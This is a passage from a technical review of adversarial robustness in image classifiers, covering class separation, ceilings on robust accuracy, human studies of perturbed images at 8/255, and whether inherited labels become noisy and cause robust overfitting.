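| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

In CIFAR-10, even the closest two training images from different classes differ by 54 levels in at least one colour value. Between a test image and a training image of another class, the smallest such difference is about 56 levels, or 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet with their real labels leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

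Yang and colleagues then proved that separation makes robust classification possible. Suppose that all classes are at least $2r$ apart and that a classifier gives each input the class of its nearest example in the data. A horse image in the data is at distance 0 from the horse class and at least $2r$ from every other class. Moving it by less than $r$ changes each of these distances by less than $r$, so horse is still the closest class. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual radius. They also trained a network with access to the test images, which reached 99.99% robust accuracy on those images at a radius of 0.031. An ordinary network can therefore fit the inherited label in nearly every ball. They concluded that these datasets do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness.

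That conclusion concerns inherited labels and does not show that they are right. A dataset image of another class at distance $d$ proves only that $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is at most $d$. Countless unphotographed images lie between a horse and a dog that differ by 54 levels, and people might start to see a dog at any point along the way. On MNIST, people gave some digits a new label after changes of 0.3, even though digits of different classes in the dataset are at least 0.737 apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements cover only sampled images, but argued that closer pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none. This is reasonable for natural photographs, but an attack constructs images that would hardly ever occur naturally.

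With random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 is still 0.125, so the same theorem guarantees a classifier that is robust at 16/255 on the training images, even though the labels have nothing to do with what the images show. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image is also almost the same, 0.479 with real labels and 0.476 with random ones. Yang and colleagues took the comparison as evidence that real classes are better separated, and the smallest distances support this. But most of the gap between a typical image and its neighbours seems to come from sparse sampling, because 50,000 photographs cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional space.

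Separation also does not guarantee alignment, because an image in a well-separated dataset can still lie closer to another class than to the other members of its own (*Adversarial Feature Alignment*, 2024). The distance between classes does not determine how robust a trained classifier will be, either. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared three versions of MNIST, rescaled to have the same distance between classes, and found robust accuracies of 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%.

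### Ceilings on robust accuracy

If the balls around images of different classes overlap, no classifier can reach a robust accuracy of 100%. For example, suppose images are points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 2, and people see a cat below 1 and a dog above 1. A classifier with its boundary at 1 always agrees with people, so its clean accuracy is 100%. But at a radius of 0.1, it fails the robustness test for every point between 0.9 and 1.1, because the balls around those points cross the boundary. Its robust accuracy is therefore 90%, which is the highest possible with any boundary.

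The failures are exactly the images with $\varepsilon^*(x) \le \varepsilon$. More generally, among images with a recognisable class, a classifier that agrees with people everywhere has robust accuracy equal to the share with $\varepsilon^*(x) > \varepsilon$. A reliable ceiling on robust accuracy would therefore help show how often the original label can become wrong within the radius.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived such a ceiling for two classes. If the balls around a cat and a dog share an image, any classifier must fail on at least one of the two, since it can give the shared image only one answer. Now pair off as many cats and dogs with overlapping balls as possible, using each image once. If $m$ of the $n$ images in each class find a partner, the robust error is at least

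$$\frac{m}{2n}$$

and some classifier achieves exactly this error. On the line, each cat between 0.8 and 1 pairs with the dog 0.2 further along. That is a fifth of each class, which gives the same 10% as before. Finding the best pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. Under the max norm, the lowest possible error stayed at zero up to a radius of about 0.2, or 51/255. The result holds for any classifier, but only for those 4,000 images. Like the separation measurements, it leaves out any pair that includes an unsampled image.

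Other researchers tried to fill this gap by estimating how the classes are distributed between the samples. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, started from the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on unaltered data:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x) \right]$$

If 90% of the pictures that look exactly like $x$ show cats and 10% show dogs, even the best answer for $x$ is wrong 10% of the time. This unavoidable error is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun treated robust training as spreading each image's label evenly over its ball, which blurs the classes into one another, and proved that this cannot reduce the Bayes error. They estimated each class's distribution by placing a small bump of probability on every sample and adding the bumps up. For CIFAR-10, this gave a ceiling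 of 67.49% on robust accuracy. The best certified robust accuracy they cite, which counts only images with a mathematical proof of robustness, was 62.84%.

The ceiling at 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius, is probably too low. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, and any classifier that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. The ceiling could hold only if the attacks on that model missed adversarial examples on about 8% of all test images, despite a radius four times as large. The error more likely lies in the density estimate. In 3,072 dimensions, bumps wide enough to bridge the gaps between photographs can easily make the classes appear to overlap more than they do.

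Overlap can also be estimated from human disagreement. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected many people's labels for every CIFAR-10 test image and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used these labels to score each image as 1, minus the share of people who chose the assigned label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. An image labelled "cat" that 70% of people call a cat and 25% a dog scores 0.55. A score of 1 means another class is just as likely as the assigned one, and a score of 2 means the label is plainly wrong.

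Zhang and Evans found that classifiers' mistakes concentrate on images with high uncertainty scores. Since an attack with radius $\varepsilon$ can succeed on any image within $\varepsilon$ of a mistake, they searched for the set of uncertain images that grows least when expanded by $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this gave a much lower ceiling on robust accuracy than earlier estimates that ignored labels. The ceiling applies only to classifiers whose mistakes fall on images about as uncertain as those that current models get wrong, so other classifiers could exceed it. The human labels also describe unaltered photographs, so they can't be used to determine what people would see after an attack.

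### A theorem about all possible images

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that if a class contains at most half of all the images a given format can store, then nearly every image in the class can be moved out of it by a small perturbation. This seems to rule out guaranteeing an unchanged class with a small pixel limit, whatever the classifier, including a human. The paper measures perturbations with the $p$-norm, $(\sum_i |\Delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which gives the ℓ2 norm at $p = 2$ and approaches the max norm as $p$ grows.

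For images with $n \times n$ pixels, $h$ colour channels and $b$ bits per value, and for $p \ge 2$, fewer than a share $2e^{-c^2/2}$ of the images in such a class can withstand all perturbations of size

$$\left( c + \frac{2n\sqrt{h}}{2^b} \right)^{2/p}$$

For CIFAR-10's format, $n = 32$, $h = 3$ and $b = 8$. Setting $c = 3.26$ makes the share about 1% and the size $3.69^{2/p}$. Under the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of length 3.69 is therefore enough to change the class of about 99% of the images. At $p = 10$ the size is 1.30, and as $p$ grows it falls towards 1, which is the full range from black to white. Under the max norm, the theorem therefore shows only that an attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can change the image's class.

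The result cannot be extended to 8/255 under the max norm, because a simple classifier is a counterexample. It uses only the red value of the top-left pixel and puts an image in class A if that value is 127 or less, so class A contains exactly half of all images. A change of up to eight levels can move an image out of class A only if its red value is at least 120. The other 120 of the class's 128 possible red values are safe, so 93.75% of the class is robust.

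Even under the ℓ2 norm, the theorem counts every possible arrangement of pixels, of which photographs are a vanishingly small fraction. Small perturbations could move 99% of a class's arrangements out of it while every photograph in the class stayed robust. Dai and Gifford applied their result to human vision by assuming that people would leave at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which implies that a small ℓ2 perturbation can make most labelled images meaningless. They compared this to line drawings, which change few pixels but can add a recognisable parachute to a photograph. However, a thin line has to contrast with its background to be visible, and a limit of eight levels per colour value restricts that contrast.

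## What people see in the altered images

Human judgement determines whether a perturbation leaves an image's class intact, so the natural test is to show people altered images and ask what they see. Several groups have done this, though most used perturbations larger than 8/255, a different norm or very short viewing times. Their results still show which kinds of attack affect people at all.

### Glimpses of images altered at 32/255

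*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment in which 38 people classified photographs from ImageNet. In each session, they chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. The short display gave the brain little time to re-examine the picture and made errors common enough to measure, even on unaltered photographs.

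Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so the attack targeted ten standard networks at once. A perturbation that fools many different models is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen, so it might also fool people. Some of the networks had an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, with less detail away from the centre. Every perturbation in the main test had a max norm of 32/255, four times the usual radius.

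Noise of this size can make any picture harder to recognize, so a rise in errors would prove little by itself. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version is as large and has nearly the same statistics, but its features no longer line up with the object. On two networks outside the original ten, the flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. The table shows how many viewers did worse with the upright perturbation. Most people took part in more than one group.

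| Choice | Viewers | Less accurate than on unaltered images | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Across all answers, the difference between upright and flipped perturbations was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an airplane perturbed towards "dog" at 40/255. In all three groups, people picked the attack's target more than half the time, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the target class.

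This is evidence of an influence on hurried viewers, which is much weaker than a change of class. Elsayed and colleagues chose a radius at which an unhurried viewer would still name the original class, and concluded that they had fooled people without changing what the images showed. They judged mostly by eye that the content was unchanged. In one exception they published, which they had not used in the experiment, a cat that already looked a little like a dog became convincingly doglike even on long viewing. They saw a greater likeness to a dog even at 8/255.

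They also pointed out that anyone who wants to fool people who have time to look will need a better way to establish an image's true class than people's own labels. Adversarial training has the same problem, because an altered image keeps the original's label, which is wrong if people who have time to look see another class. All seven researchers, working with a larger team, later found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) that subtle perturbations can sway people as well as models.

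### Attacks on robust models

The 2018 experiment used ten standard networks, whose gradients look mostly like noise. Attacks on adversarially trained models should affect people more, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a very large difference. They recruited 119 people online and used ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from nine animal classes. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose one of nine labelled buttons with no time limit.

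PGD generated the perturbations under an ℓ2 limit. The attacked models were a standard network and three adversarially trained versions of it, with ℓ2 training radii of 1, 3 and 10. The table gives results for perturbations of length up to 30, with the model trained at radius 3 as the robust one.

| Perturbation | Effect on people's answers |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Errors rose from 11.6% to 13.4% |
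| Attack on the standard model | Almost no effect |
| Attack on the robust model | About 90% no longer named the original class |
| Attack on the robust model, aimed at a chosen class | About 60% named the chosen class (guessing gives 11%) |
| Blend with a photograph of the chosen class | No rise in answers naming the chosen class |

These rates include a correction for inattention. Some trials showed a plain circle or triangle, which an attentive viewer should never get wrong, and the errors on them gave an estimate of how often each person answered at random. If that share is $\gamma$ and the person gives some answer at an observed rate $\hat{p}$, the corrected rate is

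$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - \gamma/9}{1 - \gamma}$$

If a person guesses on 5% of trials, correcting for those guesses raises an observed 58% to about 60%. The average lapse rate was 4.9%, so the correction makes little difference.

Viewing time does not explain the effect either. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* repeats the experiment with image changes of length 20, and people made about as many errors with up to 800 milliseconds to look as with 200. Gaziv and colleagues could also aim an attack at two classes at once, such as frog and bird, and people often recognised both in the result. Images like these would count as ambiguous examples in adversarial training.

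A length of 30 is more than the usual radius allows, however. With 150,528 colour values per image, the longest perturbation within 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

The 90% and 60% rates therefore come from perturbations about two and a half times as long as the longest that fits within 8/255. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 20 levels. Gaziv and colleagues also tried attacks under the max norm and judged by eye that these changed images in much the same way. But models trained under that norm, the usual one for CIFAR-10, were clearly worse at steering people towards a chosen class.

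Two follow-ups from the same laboratory used robust models to steer vision for other purposes. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. On the first day they measured how small groups of recording sites responded to photographs, and overnight they fitted a network to those responses. The next day they showed the monkeys new photographs with barely visible perturbations that the network predicted would push activity in a chosen direction. The average shift in that direction was about two and a half times the unintended shift, although the network had predicted a larger and cleaner effect. The experiment shows control over nerve cells, but because the monkeys only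 had to look at the screen, it does not show what they saw.

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used perturbations from robust models to strengthen an image's true class rather than a different one. People then named the true class correctly more often. The features added by a robust model's gradient can therefore help viewers as well as mislead them, depending on which class the perturbation targets.

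Robust models and people do not always draw the line between classes in the same place. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), but their average had to be close to 50% because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two models. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. Those models agreed with individual viewers 67.3% of the time, whereas viewers agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A change in a robust model's answer is therefore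 a poor substitute for asking people what an altered image shows.

### The CIFAR-10 count at 8/255

The most direct evidence about the usual radius comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at a little over 70%. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images, then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For a network with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ generated images of perfect quality, the formula is

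$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither reduces the constant 0.48. A line fitted in the same study converts loss into robust accuracy, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. At a loss of 0.48 it gives 0.898, so even with unlimited computing power and data, the classifier would be wrong on about 10% of attacked images. Reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the study's best model.

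This is a long extrapolation, and its result depends on the formula. Another formula in the same paper leaves a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% on the line. If there is a limit near 90%, it may be because some attacked images no longer show the class on their label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on people.

Their best model had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, assigned one of the ten classes to each of the 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the unaltered versions. They were 25% less accurate on the attacked images on average, and each was at least 21% less accurate.

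Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as still valid if at least two of its four raters gave the inherited label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This rule allows for lucky guesses. If four raters guess at random among ten classes, at least one of them is right on 34% of images, but at least two are right on only 5%. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 28% of the model's failures and 7.3% of the whole test set.

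About 284 of the invalid images (39%) were deceptive, meaning that most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. The published examples include a cat that had become a bird and a horse that had become a dog. The other 443 or so were ambiguous. One rater described attacked images whose objects had partly blurred into the background.

Bartoldson and colleagues then rescored their model without the invalid images. It had answered 7,371 images correctly, and all 727 invalid images were among its failures, so its robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to

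$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000 - 727} = \frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} \approx 79.49\%$$

The human estimate is based on the assumption that people would also correctly label the 7,371 images the model got right. On the other 2,629, the three people gave the inherited label about 1,675 times on average, for a total of 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. GPT-4 gave the inherited label on 1,160 of the 2,629, so its total, calculated the same way, was 85.31%.

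| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points and barely changes the gap between them. Most of the model's failures were on images that at least one rater could still recognize. Drift can account for roughly a quarter of the errors under attack, and the rest look like mistakes by the model.

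### Weak points of the count

All three human raters belonged to the research team, and with so few raters, one person's habits can decide whether an image is valid. The rule also counts answers from GPT-4, a model that gave the inherited label on only 44% of the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged the small number of raters and put some images in a public online quiz so others could add to the data.

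Ambiguous images especially need more viewers because people disagree about them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, 2025) generated nearly 20,000 pictures of digits that were borderline for classifiers and collected about six answers for each from a pool of 246 people. More than half of the pictures drew conflicting answers. The classifiers' uncertainty did not reliably predict this disagreement. For one network, the correlation between the two was only 0.08, though it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. The pictures came from an image generator without a pixel limit, so they cannot be used to estimate how often PGD produces such cases.

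The 2,629 images were unusually hard even before the attack. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 unaltered test images, which make up about a quarter of its failures. The average person was right on about 64% of the attacked images, a drop of 25% from the unaltered versions. If that means 25 percentage points, people also misread 11% of the unaltered versions, and if it is a relative drop, they misread 15%.

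The 90.46% accuracy means that the average person made about 954 errors on the attacked images, but they would have made about 300 to 400 on the same images without an attack. The attack therefore lowers human accuracy by about 6 percentage points across the whole test set, and the other 3 to 4 points of the shortfall come from photographs that were already hard to recognize. The validity rule does not separate these two sources of error because it does not consider the unaltered images, so some of the 727 images may have been unreadable before the attack.

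The rule is lenient in another respect, because an image still counts as valid if two people see a dog and the third confidently sees a horse. The figures in the table imply that the average person gave the inherited label to only about 83% of the valid images that the model misclassified. The valid group must therefore contain many images with mixed or weak content, which are also examples of semantic drift.

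Nobody looked at the 7,371 images that the model got right. The human estimate treats them all as readable, so it is too high if people would misread any of them. If people misread 2% of these images, the estimate would fall from 90.46% to about 89%. Some of the images could also be invalid, if the attack blurred the object for people while the model still gave the inherited label. Bartoldson and colleagues also noted that the attack targeted their model. An attack designed against people could cause more human errors, so the estimate does not measure human robustness the way researchers measure a model's.

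The scaling limit of about 90% and the human estimate of 90.46% may be close partly by coincidence. The limit describes attacks on a hypothetical model far more robust than any existing one, while the human estimate describes attacks on an existing model. If attacks add more visible class content as models become more robust, people should do worse on images made by attacking the hypothetical model.

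The count also comes from a finished model under a benchmark attack, whereas adversarial training uses a weaker attack on a model that is still changing. Bartoldson and colleagues gave only one example for the training attack, the photograph that could be either a horse or a dog. AutoAttack altered the same photograph so much that people rejected the label "horse", and ten steps of PGD produced part of that change. The researchers called this result preliminary. Nobody has measured the share of such images in training, and it could be well below 7.3%.

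### A lecture audience at 8/255

A second observation at the usual radius came from a dispute about a defence. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) examined an attack that had apparently broken a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and image resolutions. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and because of a coding error, each round applied its 8/255 limit to the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The perturbation reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could grow to 160/255. The attack's developers acknowledged the mistake.

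Fort then attacked a stronger version of the classifier and kept the perturbations within 8/255. Some of the successful attacks seemed to change what the images showed. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, Fort presented two of these images with a short list of possible classes. The audience overwhelmingly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the classifier did.

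The demonstration agrees with the deceptive images in the CIFAR-10 count, but it is weak evidence. Fort chose the two images and gave no vote counts, and there is no record of how the audience would have labelled the unaltered photographs. The short list of possible answers is a more serious problem. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined earlier claims that people and networks interpret adversarial images alike, and traced much of the agreement to the answer options participants were given. It describes participants making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and found that agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for such details. A grey, blurred house may well look more like a road than like anything else on a short list, but a viewer free to give any answer might not see anything in particular. The label "house" would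 still be doubtful, but because the image had become ambiguous rather than because it now looked like a road.

### Noticing a change and seeing another class

The largest survey at 8/255 tested instead whether people could tell that an image had been altered. It had 330 participants and was part of Redgrave and Czajka (2025), *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, which mainly proposed a training method that leaves the important parts of an image unperturbed. The images were photographs of birds at 224 × 224 pixels. Each participant first saw examples of altered and unaltered pictures, then judged 50 images: ten photographs, each in its original form and with perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

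People almost always missed the perturbations at 1/255, but they noticed most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255. The misses at 1/255 show that people weren't simply answering "perturbed" every time. That strategy would have been right 80% of the time overall, since four fifths of the images were altered.

The survey is good evidence against the common description of 8/255 as imperceptible, at least for larger photographs and for viewers who know what to look for. It does not show that 80% of the images had lost their class, because noise in the sky around a bird is easy to notice but leaves the bird as recognisable as before. Similarly, in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, viewers could see the flipped perturbations at 32/255, but these misled them less than the upright ones did. Redgrave and Czajka did not ask anyone to name the bird, so their survey does not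 measure which class people saw in the altered images, which is what matters for adversarial training.

A low detection rate would not prove that the original labels still fit the altered images, either. People who cannot tell an altered image from its original side by side have no reason to label the two differently. But participants in the survey judged one image at a time, so a perturbation could go unnoticed because it made the image look convincingly like a different class. Someone who sees a deceptive image from the CIFAR-10 count without the original horse may report a picture of a dog.

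## How inherited labels become label noise

An inherited label can become partly wrong even when most people would still choose it. Suppose 95 of 100 viewers call a photograph a ship and five call it an airplane, and an attack changes the split to 80 and 20. "Ship" is still the best single label, but a fifth of the viewers now disagree with it. Dong and colleagues described an image's true label as a probability distribution over the classes, which the attack shifts while the assigned label stays the same. They called the mismatch between the two label noise, the usual term for wrong labels in a training set, and proposed that it explains why adversarially trained classifiers lose robustness when training runs too long.

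### From a shifted distribution to wrong labels

The total variation distance measures how far apart two label distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$\|P - Q\|_{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of classes. For the ship, it is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

Dong and colleagues linked this distance to wrong labels with an example in which all images are identical and their label is certain. An attack lowers the probability of the true class from 1 to $1 - \eta$ and spreads $\eta$ evenly over the other classes, so the distance between the two distributions is $\eta$. Take $\eta = 0.1$ and 1,000 copies of a ship. If 1,000 people each labelled one altered copy, about 900 would write "ship" and 100 would write something else. In training, all 1,000 copies keep the label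 "ship", so about 100 labels differ from what people would have written. A 10% shift in every image therefore has the same effect as at least 10% wrong labels, even though "ship" remains the most likely class for every copy.

The count is right, but these errors differ from ordinary label noise. If an annotator mislabels 100 of 1,000 nearly identical ships, the labels conflict, and a network can fit them only by memorising individual images. In the example, all the copies have the same label, so a network can fit them by always predicting "ship". Training then makes the network overconfident by pushing the probability of "ship" towards 1 when 0.9 would be right. Labels conflict only when images of different classes drift towards each other, for instance when an altered ship and an altered airplane look alike but keep their original labels.

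### A lower bound on the noise

For a whole training set, the share of wrong labels is at least the average distance between the assigned and true label distributions, minus a small allowance for chance. Dong and colleagues combined this fact with a bound on how far an attack shifts the distribution. According to their Theorem 4.3, the share $p_e$ of wrong labels among $N$ altered images satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

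$$p_e \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,(1 - q)}{2L} - \frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Only the first term is positive. It grows with the radius $\varepsilon$ and shrinks as the data quality $q$ rises. Here $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned label on the unaltered images, $L$ is the steepest rate at which this probability changes near an image, and $\sigma_m$ is its smallest curvature. The second term accounts for the largest curvature, $\sigma_M$, because the probability may level off before the attack completes its step. The third term accounts for chance and is tiny for a large dataset, about 0.007 for 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.01$.

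An invented input with a single value $x$ shows the sizes involved. Let the true probability of the label be $1 - x^2$, with one rival class, and ignore chance. At $x = 0.4$ the probability is 0.84. An attack with a radius of 0.1 moves the input to 0.5 and lowers the probability to 0.75, a distance of 0.09. The curvature is 2 everywhere in absolute size, and the slope within the ball is at most 1, so the bound is

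$$\frac{0.1 \times 2 \times 0.16}{2 \times 1} - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{4} = 0.011$$

The bound holds, but it is only about an eighth of the actual shift.

### Where the theorem falls short

At $x = 0$ the label is certain, so $1 - q$ is zero and the positive term vanishes. The same happens in the example with the identical ships, whose labels are certain at the start. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any noise for the clearest photographs, although an attack may still make them ambiguous.

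The curvature condition is harder to accept. The proof compares each image with the nearest one whose label is certain, and it requires a curvature of at least $\sigma_m$ in every direction between the two. Dong and colleagues defined $\sigma_m$ as the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives and assumed that it is positive, so the probability must curve upwards in every direction. But at the image with the certain label, the probability is at its maximum of 1 and can only be flat or curve downwards. Using the absolute size of the curvature removes this contradiction, but the condition is still unrealistic because a single flat direction makes $\sigma_m$ zero. For example, slightly brightening a corner of the sky should not change the probability of "ship". The theorem also omits a factor of up to 3,072 that the second term needs for CIFAR-10 under the max norm, because a perturbation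 with a max norm of $\varepsilon$ can have a squared ℓ2 length of $3{,}072\,\varepsilon^2$.

The theorem also assumes an attacker who knows the true label distribution and follows its gradient, as if PGD could run on human judgement. Dong and colleagues extended the result to real classifiers by arguing that adversarial training brings a model's predictions close to the true distribution, and by subtracting the remaining error from the bound. This error is larger than the effect. Let $f$ be the model's probability for the label, $L_\theta$ its steepest rate of change, and $r$ the distance to the nearest image on which the model is certain. The proof relies on $1 - f \le L_\theta r$ and $\sigma_m r \le L_\theta$, which together give $(1 - f)\,\sigma_m \le L_\theta^2$. Per unit of radius, the positive part of the extended bound is

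$$\frac{(1 - f)\,\sigma_m}{2 L_\theta} \le \frac{L_\theta}{2}$$

With ten classes, the subtracted part is at least $2.8\,L_\theta$, so the extended bound is below zero for any training set and gives no information about label noise. The evidence for label noise therefore has to come from experiments.

### Robust overfitting

Dong and colleagues wanted to explain robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training images but gets worse on new ones. Standard image classifiers seldom suffer much from this, even if they fit every training image, but adversarially trained classifiers do. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images shortly after the training schedule first cut the step size at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training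 set). By the end of training it misclassified 51.4%, although its error on attacked training images had kept falling.

Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They tried smoother schedules, penalties on large weights and stronger image augmentation, but none worked better on its own than early stopping. With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched nearly all the gains reported for newer algorithms. A method meant to prevent robust overfitting should therefore be expected to beat the best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training as well as the last one.

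*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) had already given some reason to suspect the labels. It reports that networks that fit wrong labels become easier to attack, and that in theory even a few wrong labels are enough to cause this. In its experiments, adversarial training avoided fitting some of the wrong labels, but not all.

### Fixed images, random noise and longer training

Dong and colleagues tested whether altered images with inherited labels cause overfitting even when the attack does not adapt to the network. They used an adversarially trained classifier to alter 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran standard training on this fixed set. The network clearly overfitted with perturbations of size 16/255, but not on the unaltered images. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting either, even at 80/255, which they chose so that the test error would be about as high as with the attack.

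The experiment shows that robust overfitting doesn't require an attack that changes during training, and that corrupting the images is not enough to produce it. It is weaker evidence that the labels were wrong. The overfitting was prominent only at relatively large radii, and 16/255 is twice the usual radius. The experiment also didn't test what people saw in the altered images. Gaussian noise differs from an attack in more than its effect on the label, because it is unrelated to the image's class and a network can learn to ignore it. Upside-down perturbations, like those Elsayed and colleagues showed to human viewers, would be a better control.

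Two further results are consistent with the theorem's first term. In adversarial training on 5,000 images, robust overfitting disappeared at small radii. At a radius of 8/255, it weakened when the training set contained only images that an ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers labelled with high confidence, which Dong and colleagues used as a proxy for data quality. But these images are also the easiest to learn, so the second result fits any theory that attributes robust overfitting to difficult images.

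They also trained for much longer than usual. With a fixed step size, the robust test error of a fairly large network fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs, a pattern called double descent. The error of a medium-sized network only fell and rose, and that of a small one fell throughout. In standard training, double descent often appears only if many labels are wrong. Rice and colleagues had considered double descent and robust overfitting separate phenomena, because making networks wider improved robustness while training them for longer reduced it. The longer runs suggest that robust overfitting is the rise in the middle of a double descent. This is the most distinctive evidence for label noise, but it rests on a resemblance to standard training with wrong labels, and other sources of difficulty might produce the same curve.

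### Larger radii and features shared between classes

If noise grows with the radius and causes robust overfitting, training beyond 8/255 should make the overfitting worse. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found smaller drops instead:

| Training radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the best |
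|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

The negative $\varepsilon^2$ term in Theorem 4.3 does not explain this, because a falling lower bound does not mean the noise itself falls. Still, the result is only weak evidence against the label noise account, because the drop as a fraction of the best accuracy is about the same at all three radii, and a network that has difficulty fitting its training images at 16/255 may memorise them less.

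Wei and colleagues explained robust overfitting without assuming that any labels are wrong. Some features belong to several classes, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. A wheel helps tell an automobile from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck". The label "automobile" assigns zero probability to "truck", so the loss penalises that rise. Early in training, the network still benefits from shared features. Once the loss is low, the network can lower it further by relying less on these features, and it becomes worse at recognising new images under attack.

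To measure how much the classes shared features, they calculated each internal feature's contribution to each class's score, then added up the positive cosine similarities between the classes' contributions. At 8/255, the total fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training. At 16/255, it reached only 17.5, so the network had fewer shared features to lose. The total tracks the loss of robustness well, but the comparison does not establish which causes the other.

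### Hard images and memorised ones

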